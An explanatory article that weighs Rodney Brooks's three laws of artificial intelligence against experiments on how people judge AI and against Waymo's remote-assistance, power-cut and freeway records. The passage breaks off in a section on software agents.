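# Rodney Brooks's three laws of artificial intelligence

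## What do the three laws say, and where did they come from?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, published his three laws of artificial intelligence on his blog in July 2024. They describe how people judge AI systems and how those systems perform in everyday use. The first is that people who see an AI system do one task overestimate what else it can do. The second is that most successful AI systems have a person somewhere who corrects or completes their work. The third is that rare situations take decades to find and fix unless the people deploying a system tightly restrict its use.

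Brooks is an emeritus professor at MIT, where he ran the AI laboratory and then the combined computer science and AI laboratory. MIT CSAIL's biographical page *Rodney Brooks* lists him as a founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner; Rethink Robotics, which closed in 2018; and Robust AI, where he is chief technology officer.

That last job gives him a commercial interest in the laws. Winn (2026), in *Helping robots fit into the human workplace*, describes Robust AI's product, a wheeled warehouse cart named Carter that workers can cut off, push aside with one hand or direct by gesture. A machine like that suits a world in which AI needs people close by and a restricted place to work. The company reposted the laws on its own site as *3 Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, with Brooks signing as its technology chief, and Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026),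 compares its robots favourably with the driverless taxis of Waymo, which rely on crews of human helpers. So he gains if readers believe the laws. (The influence may also run the other way: somebody who believed them would build this sort of robot.)

### Law 1: performance and competence

The first law in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* is that people who watch an AI system perform a task "immediately estimate its general competence in areas that seem related", and their estimate is usually "wildly overinflated".

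The law depends on the distinction between *performance*, which is what people see a system do on a particular task, and *competence*, which is the wider ability that would let it do related tasks too. Guessing competence from performance works well with other people, and *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) gives some everyday examples. A stranger who gives sensible directions in a foreign city can probably also explain how to pay on the bus. People also infer low competence from poor performance. If a shop worker sends a customer who wants electrical fittings to the garden tools, the customer will ask somebody else where the bathroom fixtures are.

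The habit fails when people apply it to AI. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, anyone would assume that this person knows what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far it flies, whether one can eat it, and whether a three-month-old could join the game. The image-labelling programs of 2017 produced the same caption but could answer none of those questions, because they could only label images and had no way to take questions. Crediting such a program with the knowledge behind a human caption was an error of *overgeneralized competence*, which means assuming that an AI has the wider ability of a person who performs the same task. The example is dated, since current models that accept pictures and text answer such questions easily, but the error could still occur with a newer system and a harder set of related tasks.

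The law claims that observers immediately generalize from a system's performance on one task, and that their estimates of its competence are far too high. The first claim could be true without the second, since people might generalize instantly and be about right. To test both, a researcher could show people a system doing one task, record how well they expect it to do on related tasks, and then run the system on those tasks. Estimates close to the results, or below them, would count against the second claim. If observers held off on generalizing, or generalized much less from a machine than from a person, that would count against the first.

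The second claim is vague because it doesn't quantify "wildly". It also compares people's estimates with a machine's ability, which can change. If systems become more broadly capable while people keep estimating as before, the overestimate will shrink even though nobody has become a better judge.

Brooks's example in 2024 is the enthusiasm for large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on text to predict what comes next and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. He adds that LLMs cannot reason at all, but the first law does not depend on that claim. It could also hold for a machine that reasons, as long as people believed the machine could do much more than it could.

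### Law 2: the person in the loop

The second law is that most "successful AI deployments have a human somewhere in the loop", and that the human's intelligence "smooths the edges". A *human in the loop* is a user or hidden worker who corrects, completes or approves what an AI system does. Brooks describes two ways this happens.

In the first case, the user makes up for the system's limits, often without noticing. A search engine's top result does not have to be the right one, because the user picks from a page of results. A Roomba has a handle so that its owner can pick it up and move it when it gets stuck.

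In the second, the company hides the helpers. Brooks says that both of the large driverless-taxi services in San Francisco had remote staff who got the cars out of trouble "every couple of minutes". Such help is called *remote assistance*, in which a distant worker sends advice or instructions to a vehicle or robot that otherwise acts by itself. He also cites an online retailer's shops without checkouts, where he says people in India spent an hour or more per customer watching video to see what had gone into the basket. His third example is robots that deliver food on university campuses.

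The post gives no sources for these strong factual claims. The shop example also fits the law poorly, because the retailer had closed those shops, so they are hardly a *successful* deployment with a person in the loop. The example does show why hidden labour matters to the first law, because an observer who does not know about the workers in India will credit the machine with their work.

An earlier version of the second law, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (Brooks, 2021), was that nearly every successful deployment has either a person in the loop or a very low cost of failure. The 2024 law is worse for dropping the second option. In the 2017 essay, Brooks complained that web pages kept showing him advertisements for airline tickets after he had bought one. Nobody corrects this mistake, and nobody needs to, because a wasted advertisement costs almost nothing. The 2021 wording covers such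 a system, but under the 2024 wording it is an exception unless the person seeing the advertisement counts as the human in the loop.

That second escape is a real weakness. The human in the law can be "the person they are helping", and nearly every AI system helps somebody, so the law could never fail if merely having a user were enough. It can be tested only if the person has to be making up for the system's errors. The test is to remove the corrections and see whether the system still does its job well enough for people to keep it. Because the law is about "most" deployments, one system that passes this test would not refute it, but a tally of successful deployments in which the majority passed would.

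### Law 3: the long tail

The third law concerns systems deployed "without carefully boxing in" how people use them. For such systems there is "always a long tail of special cases", which engineers need decades to find and fix. A *long tail* is a very large number of situations that are each rare but together common.

Brooks uses chess to explain the condition. Claude Shannon outlined how a computer might play it in 1950, but no program beat the world champion until IBM's Deep Blue did in the 1990s. It won because faster computers could search further ahead, without programmers having to treat odd positions one by one. This worked because chess is a *closed world*, where the rules fix every situation that can arise. A road is an *open world*, where unlisted things can happen, such as Brooks's examples of tornadoes, tumbleweed and sheets of styrofoam. He is rude about people who ask for another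 ten billion dollars' worth of computing power, because he expects that it will not deal with these cases as it dealt with chess positions. Evidence could prove him wrong on this part of the law.

A hypothetical example shows why a long tail of rare events is slow to clear. If 10,000 kinds of odd event can happen on the road, and each kind turns up on average once in ten million miles, a car meets some odd event about every thousand miles. Yet after a test fleet has driven ten million miles, roughly 37% of the kinds will not have appeared (the chance of missing any given kind is about 1/*e*). Fixing one kind deals with only a ten-thousandth of the odd events a car meets.

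The same calculation shows a gap in the law. A fleet ten times as large covers the miles needed to find the cases ten times as fast, so the law's "decades" figure depends on fleets staying small or the cases being hard to fix.

The law ends with the sentence "Paradoxically all those fixes are AI-complete themselves." People in the field call a problem *AI-complete* when solving it would take an AI with general, human-like ability. When a reader asked in the comments what he meant, Brooks replied that to fix the particular problem "you need a complete AI system that is more powerful" than the one the fix would give you.

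Read literally, that conflicts with the sentence before it. If each repair needed a stronger AI than the one under repair, engineers would be stuck at the first repair and could not spend decades making more. The body of the post suggests a milder claim, that patching is possible but close to endless, and only general ability would handle all the rare events. Human drivers deal with surprises using abilities that have nothing to do with driving, while a system without such abilities needs training for every one of "a million" rare events. By Brooks's own reasoning, a system that did acquire general abilities would escape the law.

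Brooks calls the practical alternative *boxing in*, which means restricting where and how a system operates so that it doesn't encounter the rare cases. His 2018 post *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* gives the example of driverless airport trains. Glass walls and doors keep passengers off the track, and the track never crosses a footpath, so the train doesn't need to be able to handle pedestrians.

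A system that worked in an open world, without tight restrictions, would count against the third law if its makers reduced its rare failures to a tolerable level within a few years. So would ordinary, narrow repairs that still worked when the same kind of problem came back in a new form. But every real deployment has some restrictions, so a defender of the law can always say afterwards that a success was boxed in. Anyone testing the law has to decide how much restriction counts as boxing in before looking at the results.

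### Where the laws came from

Brooks had published most of these ideas before 2024. Brooks (2015) made the first law's point in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, an essay for the website Edge. In the 2017 essay he added the Frisbee example and early forms of the other two laws, writing that search engines rely on their users' judgement and that deployment of self-driving cars "takes decades, not years". As evidence, he noted that a van built by Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich drove itself 20 kilometres down a public freeway in 1987, but that thirty years later nobody had such cars in regular service.

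In the 2017 essay, though, Brooks mostly attributed the delay to the cost and long life of hardware. Cars stay on the road for decades, and factories run old control equipment because it works. By 2024 his argument rested mainly on rare cases instead. The two explanations need different evidence, since a slow rollout may show only that cars are expensive to replace.

Brooks had put all three laws together by 14 May 2024, when he ended a keynote at the MIT Sloan CIO Symposium, a conference for corporate technology chiefs, with a list headed "My Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence". Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2024) summarized the talk the following month. His version of the third law lacks the sentence about AI-complete fixes, but he included it when he discussed the talk again in September, so it is unclear whether Brooks added it for the blog. According to its blurb, the symposium would help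 executives tell what was nearly ready to deploy from what lay "in an uncertain distant future". The laws read naturally as advice to that audience not to judge a product by its demonstration, and to ask who is helping it and where it has to work.

Brooks published a separate set of laws, *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, in the same month as the AI laws, and the two sets are easy to mix up. He says that a robot must be able to do what its appearance suggests it can, and that it must not take away people's ability to act when it shares a space with them. He also says that robot technology needs ten years or more beyond the laboratory to become reliable, and another ten for each further "nine" of reliability. These laws concern physical machines that customers pay for, while the AI laws also cover software.

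Brooks named the robotics set in honour of two science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Asimov's three laws are commands to fictional robots: do not harm a human, obey orders, and protect yourself. OODA Loop's *Asimov’s Laws of Robotics Need an Update for AI* traces them to a 1942 story. Brooks's AI laws contain no commands and are more like Clarke's, which the 2017 essay calls "adages". According to one of Clarke's laws, a distinguished but elderly scientist who declares something impossible is very probably wrong. Brooks said in 2017 that he should perhaps be wary of that one himself.

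Brooks's three laws are rules of thumb from someone who has built robots for almost five decades. He did not derive them from a theory or measure them on a sample of AI systems, and he chose the examples in the post because they fit. The words "usually" and "most" allow for exceptions in the first two laws, but "always" in the third does not. In *Peer Review*, Brooks describes everything on the blog as opinion, worthwhile only if readers have found his earlier opinions to be right in some way.

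## Do people overestimate an AI after watching it do one thing well?

People who have one skill usually have related ones. Someone who can translate a legal contract can nearly always summarize it too, so an employer who has seen the translation doesn't need to test the summary separately. This inference works because the same schooling and practice tend to produce both skills. A machine may have learned to translate in some other way, without learning to summarize, and an observer who assumes it can do both will then overestimate it.

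Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of people who can do task A can also do task B, but only 30% of AI systems that can do A can also do B. An observer who sees an AI system do A and judges it as they would a person will put its chance of doing B at 90%, which is 60 percentage points too high.

The same habit can produce an underestimate. Suppose A is easy and B is hard, and only 5% of people who fail A can do B, but half of the systems that fail A can. An observer who applies the human rate to a system that fails A will underestimate its chance of doing B by 45 percentage points. Observers can also underestimate a system after it succeeds. Most people who write a good paragraph in English can't write one in Finnish, but a large language model that can do the first can usually do the second. Anyone who judged the model as they would an English writer would underestimate its Finnish.

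The mechanism therefore predicts that people will misjudge an AI, but not whether they will overestimate or underestimate it, so Brooks's claim that the estimate is "usually" too high needs separate evidence. People may overestimate because they mostly see successes, since companies choose what to demonstrate and like to pick something that looks hard. This wouldn't apply to somebody who uses a system every day and sees it fail.

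### Chess, a baby and a fast talker

Brooks's first example in his 2015 essay for Edge was chess. Programs running on laptops already ranked higher than any human ever had, yet in his view they had "nowhere near human level competence at chess". A human player can explain why a type of move is good and teach it to others. The program could only show that a move led to a part of the search where the opponent had worse options, so a learner could practice against it but not use it as a teacher.

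His other case was a program that labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who gives that caption can also point to the baby. The program could only give each pixel a probability of being part of the baby, and it couldn't rule out that pixels at opposite edges of the picture were both part of the baby. Brooks thought that a collage of baby body parts could fool it, because it had no way to check where the eyes should be in relation to the feet. A robot also couldn't use it to work out where to hold a bottle or how to reach the nappy.

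Machines can now do much of this. Software routinely outlines each object in a photograph, and general-purpose models, though not the chess engines themselves, can discuss a chess move in ordinary language and explain the idea behind it to a learner. Progress has been slower on the tasks with the bottle and the nappy, which require hands. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, a May 2025 essay, Brooks points out that the human sense of touch involves at least 18 families of neurons, and says that nobody is collecting rich touch data for robots to learn from.

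An observer who believed in 2015 that the labelling program could locate the baby was still wrong, and the first law still applies, because it is about the system being observed. But Brooks also wrote that people were grossly overestimating what machines would be able to do "in the next few decades", and abilities that appeared within one decade count against that forecast.

Brooks may also overestimate the humans he compares AI with. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word *anthropofabulation* for the bias of judging a nonhuman's performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Brooks's chess player seems to be an example of such an inflated standard, since many strong players find a move by feel and explain it badly afterwards.

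The 2025 essay applies the first law to technologies that sound or look like people. Brooks calls fluent language "the classic con", in which a fast talker convinces people that there is more to them than there is. People who write easily can usually reason and know a lot, so observers assume that a language model can do the same, and then that it can do any office job. Similarly, people expect a human-shaped robot to do whatever a human body can. Brooks again denies that language models can reason, a position that is hard to defend after AI systems found mathematical proofs in 2026. But his claim that seeming human causes people to overestimate a system can be tested separately, by checking whether they overestimate the same system less when it seems less human.

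In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), the Harvard economists Dreyfuss and Raux tested roughly this question. They had 117 people make sixty choices about whether to give a maths question to a human or an AI, with feedback after each choice. The AI was right 66% of the time both on questions that people find easy and on those they find hard, while humans were right 78% of the time on the easy questions and 23% on the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the hard questions.

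Half of the participants used an AI that had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and the other half used a neutral "black box". At the end, 34% of the first group handed both kinds of question to the AI, compared with 15% of the second. The best policy was chosen by 55% of the first group and 73% of the second. The groups were small, and Dreyfuss and Raux had picked the success rates to make overuse likely, so the 34% doesn't show how common overuse is in ordinary life. The difference between the groups is still good evidence for the lure Brooks describes, especially because it persisted through sixty rounds of feedback.

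### Do people generalize from one task to another?

People do, though more selectively than the first law might suggest. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied the *human generalization function*, their term for how people go from seeing what a model gets right or wrong to predicting where else it will succeed. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 kinds of test.

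For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when people would. It predicted that a right answer about a television sitcom wouldn't change beliefs about the AI's ability to do basic arithmetic, but that a wrong answer about chemistry would probably change beliefs about its knowledge of metabolism. This fits Brooks's wording, which limits the law to areas that "seem related". The law doesn't cover failure, though, which had a larger effect on people's beliefs than success. On average, the trained model gave a 46% chance of a changed belief after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

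The mechanism depends on observers expecting a machine's abilities to go together as a person's do. One experiment suggests that they may expect an AI's abilities to go together even more closely. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (January 2023) gave 203 people sets of trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants guessed how many questions another person, or an AI, had got right. The experimenters had matched the AIs to the people topic by topic, so strengths and weaknesses varied about equally in both. Participants still expected abilities across topics to be much more closely linked in the AI than in a person.

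After one round of feedback on a weak AI, people lowered their estimates of its performance in all four topics. This made their estimates for maths and video games less accurate, because those were already too low.

People use themselves as a template in other judgements about AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what the model GPT-4o would choose when acting for a human user. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. This result is about choices, though, and someone could misjudge a machine's choices while judging its skills quite well.

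The AI systems in these experiments are now old. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) avoided this problem by using a simulated assistant whose answers were written in advance. Its 240 participants worked with the assistant on three tasks, in varying order, for ten rounds each. The assistant was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning a trip and 90% at answering questions about pictures. After every round, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of getting the next one right.

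People carried their impressions from one job to the next. If a participant's estimate at the end of one job was ten points higher, their starting estimate for the next was about three points higher (a simpler analysis gave four). This confirms that observers generalize, but they carried over only about a third of the difference, which is far less than crediting a machine with everything a person could do. Low estimates carried over too, so somebody who came from the grammar job, with its 70% error rate, would tend to start too low on the pictures.

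Biswas and colleagues treat any influence of an AI's performance at one job on expectations about an unrelated job as irrational, which seems too strict. A real system that does badly at one job may well be a poor system, and the participants couldn't have known that the experimenters had set its accuracy on each job separately. Their slow learning within a job is harder to excuse. They revised their estimates only about half as far as the evidence warranted under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Participants who scored higher on AI literacy started with higher expectations.

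### Are the estimates too high?

Dreyfuss and Raux have the most useful numbers because they compared people's estimates with a real system's results question by question. They tested the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school maths test. It got 82% right and did about equally well on questions people find easy and questions they find hard. Then 911 people estimated its chance of success on ten questions each.

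People's average estimate of ChatGPT's success rate was 80%, which is almost exactly right. Its real rate was near 80% on easy and hard questions alike, but people gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and about 65% on the hardest, perhaps ten points too high and fifteen too low. Neither error is very large. These people had seen the system answer a few ordinary requests but no maths, so this is not quite the situation in Brooks's law.

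Dreyfuss and Raux then showed each participant a separate result to see how it changed their estimate for another, difficult question. Success on something people find hard raised the estimate more than success on something easy, and failure on something easy lowered it more than failure on something hard. Both reactions would be sensible for a human test-taker, but they were mistakes for ChatGPT, because how hard people found a question was almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would get it right.

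Their field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions, is a clear case of underestimation. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real exchanges in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but only some of the misunderstandings were ones a person might have made. (If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, a person might mistakenly explain where to install the seat, but wouldn't give advice on baby food.) Among parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones. Yet parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so the strange mistakes were driving people away from a good system.

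Other experiments support Brooks's claim. Before any feedback, participants in a study by Kelly and colleagues expected an AI to outscore them by 3 points out of 12, and another person to outscore them by only 0.8. After feedback on fifteen sets of questions, they still rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 points above an equally good person.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People's estimates were too high, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's own confidence, the overestimate shrank.

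The study included many questions that the models were unsure of, so that the set would range from low to high model confidence. The three models answered only 50%, 55% and 63% of them correctly, so anyone whose expectations came from ordinary questions would have been too optimistic. The experiment also measured how much people trusted the answer on the screen, not what they expected of the system's other abilities.

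Vafa and colleagues concluded that a better model can mislead people more. They used their trained model of human judgements to simulate users of eight language models. When the simulated users would rely on a model if it had more than a 50% chance of success, GPT-4 matched their expectations best. When they required 99%, which makes wrong answers count very heavily, GPT-4 came last. But the margin was tiny. GPT-4 scored 0.379, while the best of the eight, a much smaller model called Alpaca, scored 0.392. No live users took part, so the result is little more than a reason to run the experiment with people.

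People may also overrate how much an AI will help them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants overestimated the time and effort a chatbot would save. The error was worst on simple tasks, where they expected the chatbot to speed them up but it slowed them down. This slowdown can happen even when the chatbot's answer is perfect, because writing the request takes time. The overestimate is a practical version of the mistake Dreyfuss and Raux found on easy maths.

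The results support a weaker law than the one Brooks wrote. People generalize from what they see, and they are often too optimistic about tasks that look easy, but they can be too pessimistic about hard tasks or after an odd mistake. None of these experiments compares people's guesses with the performance of a 2026 model. If newer models fail less often at easy tasks, people will overestimate them less on those tasks, and the larger error may now be underestimating them on hard ones.

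### When a failure hides an ability

Every comparison of this kind needs a measure of what the system can really do, and a test may not provide one. Cognitive scientists are familiar with this problem, though they use the words *performance* and *competence* slightly differently from Brooks. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) traces their distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. In this usage, competence is the internal knowledge behind a particular capacity, and performance is the observable behaviour. For example, a tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Chomsky's distinction concerns whether the knowledge for a single task exists at all, while Brooks is concerned with how many related tasks a system can do.

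Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies Chomsky's distinction to machines. When a machine fails in a way no person would, the failure may reveal a deep difference in ability or may be superficial. In the maths experiment, for example, Dreyfuss and Raux had to reformat special symbols and tables before ChatGPT could process some of the questions. Otherwise, it might have failed questions whose maths it could do, and the participants' estimates would have looked more inflated than they were.

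Success can also mislead if the question was in the system's training data. Dreyfuss and Raux got many of their questions directly from the organization that runs the test, because those questions weren't available online and so couldn't have been in ChatGPT's training data.

Firestone's argument weakens the example of the Frisbee photograph. The captioning programs had no way to take questions, so their lack of answers proves little about what they had learned. Brooks's baby photograph is the better example because he looked at how the program worked, and argued that it might detect something like an eye and something like a foot but had nothing that related the two.

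## Do working AI systems still rely on people, and do rare cases take decades to fix?

People also misjudge an AI system when they can't see who is helping it. Brooks's second law covers help from both users and hidden workers, and the two kinds of help differ mainly in who pays for it.

Roomba owners and search engine users both help the systems they use without being paid. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* reports that iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Each robot's owner helps it, so this unpaid help grows automatically with sales. A company that relies on hidden paid workers must hire more of them as it grows, or reduce how often each machine needs them.

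The checkout-free shops are Brooks's most extreme case of hidden work. If staff in India really spent an hour or more on each customer, as he says, the shops used far more labour than a cashier would have. But the shops are weak evidence for his law, because he doesn't distinguish between two jobs the staff could have been doing. The shops relied on them if they worked out the bill before the customer was charged, but might have run without them that day if they only labelled the video afterwards so that engineers could train the system on it.

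He also says that food-delivery robots need at least three people per delivery: one to load the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can take over. That count overstates how much the robots rely on people, because a human courier also needs someone to hand over the food and someone to receive it. Only the operator makes up for the robot's limits. Brooks's own warehouse robots have no remote operators, and he says "They just work." Workers nearby can still grab one and redirect it, but they are the robot's users, not hidden staff.

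### How much help does a driverless taxi get?

Driverless taxis are a better test, because Waymo runs thousands of them and has published some staffing figures. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. They served a fleet of 3,000 cars, which gave over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, and less than two minutes of an agent's time per ride. The fleet had reached 4,000 by October, when *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027.

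Brooks claimed in 2024 that remote staff helped the cars "every couple of minutes". Waymo's staffing makes that rate implausible for 2026. If the cars average 30 miles an hour, a request every two minutes is one per mile, and each agent would get a new request about every eleven seconds, day and night. Brooks gives a lower rate in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), where he writes that help "is believed to be every few miles". At one request every three miles, each agent would get one about every half minute, which is barely possible if most requests need only a glance and a click.

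California's regulator collects some data on remote assistance. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, about one every 200 miles or four per hundred rides. The count may leave out brief requests, so the true number could be higher. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation by his office, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to disclose it.

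The California rate was 4.9 stops per thousand miles in both the second and third quarters. If it stays there, a fleet five times as large will need about five times as much help. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether these services make money, which seems right.

Waymo's reply to its critics is that occasional advice to many cars is a different job from driving them. Its agents don't watch any car continuously. They answer specific questions from the car's software, which can reject the answer. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* adds that only a US-based team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle. The staffing figures support the distinction, since a taxi driver spends the whole ride driving. (They leave out other helpers, such as the gig workers who, Brooks reports, get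 around $20 to do things like shut a door that a passenger left open.)

The second law still applies to Waymo, because it requires only that a person helps where the system falls short. Remote workers' advice can also affect what a car does, even though the software is free to reject it. The senator's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

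### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a remote agent to confirm it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and some cars made the traffic jams worse while they waited.

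According to a timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator in January, the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on by themselves after over 96% of those stops, and staff retrieved the others. Some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 would not give a failure rate. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, cited reports of three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

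Brooks thought the cars seemed to be "waiting indefinitely for green lights that never came", which is hard to reconcile with 7,000 crossings. He was more convincing when he said that Waymo had kept a precaution from its testing days without enough people to support it. Waymo said it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment and was adapting them to a larger fleet.

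A small staff can serve a large fleet because cars usually need help at different times. During the power cut, hundreds of cars needed help with the same problem on the same evening. Some robotaxis also blocked others, and Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that such a jam may be hard to clear if remote staff treat each car as independent. Having one agent for 43 cars is therefore efficient on an ordinary day but leaves too few staff for a citywide emergency. Brooks says an earthquake could be worse because it might also take down the phone network.

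Within six weeks, Waymo had a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there would send fewer requests, and an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dead signals. Neither required human-like intelligence, so they count against the claim that "all those fixes" are AI-complete. They fit the rest of the third law, though, because Waymo discovered the problem by running into it and then wrote a repair for that kind of event.

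### How long would it take to repair a million rare cases?

The earlier example had 10,000 kinds of odd event. Suppose instead that there are a million, the number Brooks mentions, and that a car meets each kind once per billion miles on average. It still meets some rare event about every thousand miles. Suppose also that engineers permanently repair each kind as soon as one car in the fleet has met it. Then only kinds that no car has met before cause failures. The average distance between failures grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.718) with every billion miles the fleet drives.

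| Miles the fleet has driven | Miles between failures if every kind needs its own repair | Miles between failures if the system copes with 99% of new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 million | 1,105 | 110,500 |
| 1 billion | 2,718 | 271,800 |
| 4.6 billion | about 100,000 | about 10 million |

Fixing rare cases one kind at a time is very slow. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. In this example, that many miles would widen the gap from 1,000 miles to only about 1,300. Widening it tenfold would take 2.3 billion miles, or about eleven years at four million miles a week.

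That is close to the rule in Brooks's laws of robotics that each additional nine of reliability takes ten years. An additional nine, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, cuts failures tenfold. The match is a coincidence, since the example's numbers are invented, but it suggests how such a rule could arise and how easily it could fail. If 20,000 cars each drove as far as Waymo's did in February, they would cover 2.3 billion miles in about twenty months.

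Finding the cases would then be quick, but engineers would have to repair 900,000 kinds in those twenty months, or about 1,500 a day. If every kind needs its own hand-written repair, Brooks's "decades" may be too short an estimate.

The result is very different if a system can handle most new situations without a specific repair. One that handles 99% of new kinds of situation fails only once every 100,000 miles from its first day, a rate that one-by-one repairs would take 4.6 billion miles to reach. For example, a car that can avoid any large object in its lane doesn't need separate training for sofas and wardrobes. A limited amount of general ability can therefore replace decades of repairs, although calling those repairs *AI-complete* suggests that a system either has general ability or lacks it.

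The 99% figure is hypothetical, and real cars may be well below it. Even at that level, Waymo's February mileage would produce forty failures a week, and a fleet of 20,000 would produce roughly 270. A company with a growing fleet has to keep improving its cars to hold the number of incidents steady.

How many of Brooks's nines a system reaches also depends on what counts as a failure. Four remote-assistance stops per hundred rides would make Waymo about 96% reliable, which is less than two nines. But Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so a California ride of average length has a more than 99.999% chance of ending without an injury crash.

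The crash record is also good by human standards. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have over the same distance, using a human benchmark that excludes freeways. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million earlier miles. The study found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate than humans in Austin. On a city street, a car that can't handle a situation can usually stop and request help, so rare cases mostly cause blocked traffic. However, these results are for cars with remote staff and a restricted driving area, and the software might do worse alone.

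### Freeways and boxing in

Stopping is much more dangerous on a freeway. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that Waymo paused freeway driving in May 2026 after several cars entered sections closed for construction. Waymo updated its software to handle closures and construction better during what *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) describes as a six-week recall. It began returning to freeways in late July.

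On 5 November three driverless Waymos drove into another construction zone. The next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were controlling traffic. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the state then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas. Nearly forty years after Dickmanns's van drove itself down a freeway, the leading American robotaxi company was no longer carrying passengers on freeways.

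This is better evidence for the third law than the power cut is, because Waymo made a targeted repair and the same kind of problem came back within months. But construction zones are common, and it didn't take a billion miles of driving to discover them. They may be difficult because they differ so much from one another, in which case a lasting repair needs some of the general ability Brooks has in mind.

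*Boxing in* avoids such cases without solving them. In the example above, a restriction that kept out nine-tenths of the million kinds would immediately reduce the rate to one rare case every 10,000 miles. Reaching that rate through driving and fixes alone would take 2.3 billion miles. Waymo chooses its cities, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars behind its safety figures drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo can also tighten the restrictions for one evening, as it did when it suspended service during the power cut. But restricting where cars drive can't prevent a power cut there.

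The restrictions can also loosen. In January 2026 Brooks observed that Waymo had made no promises about when it would operate in cities with significant snow, and by November it was offering rides in Denver. The third law exempts systems whose makers carefully restrict how they are used, so Waymo's success doesn't refute it. But if a company can keep loosening the restrictions until its service covers most of the trips people want, the law could be true and still matter much less than Brooks suggests.

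### Do the laws hold for software agents?

A software agent is a program, usually built on an LLM, that carries out a long task such as writing and testing code. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, an October 2026 Infobae article, takes its figure from a securities filing by Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it themselves. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

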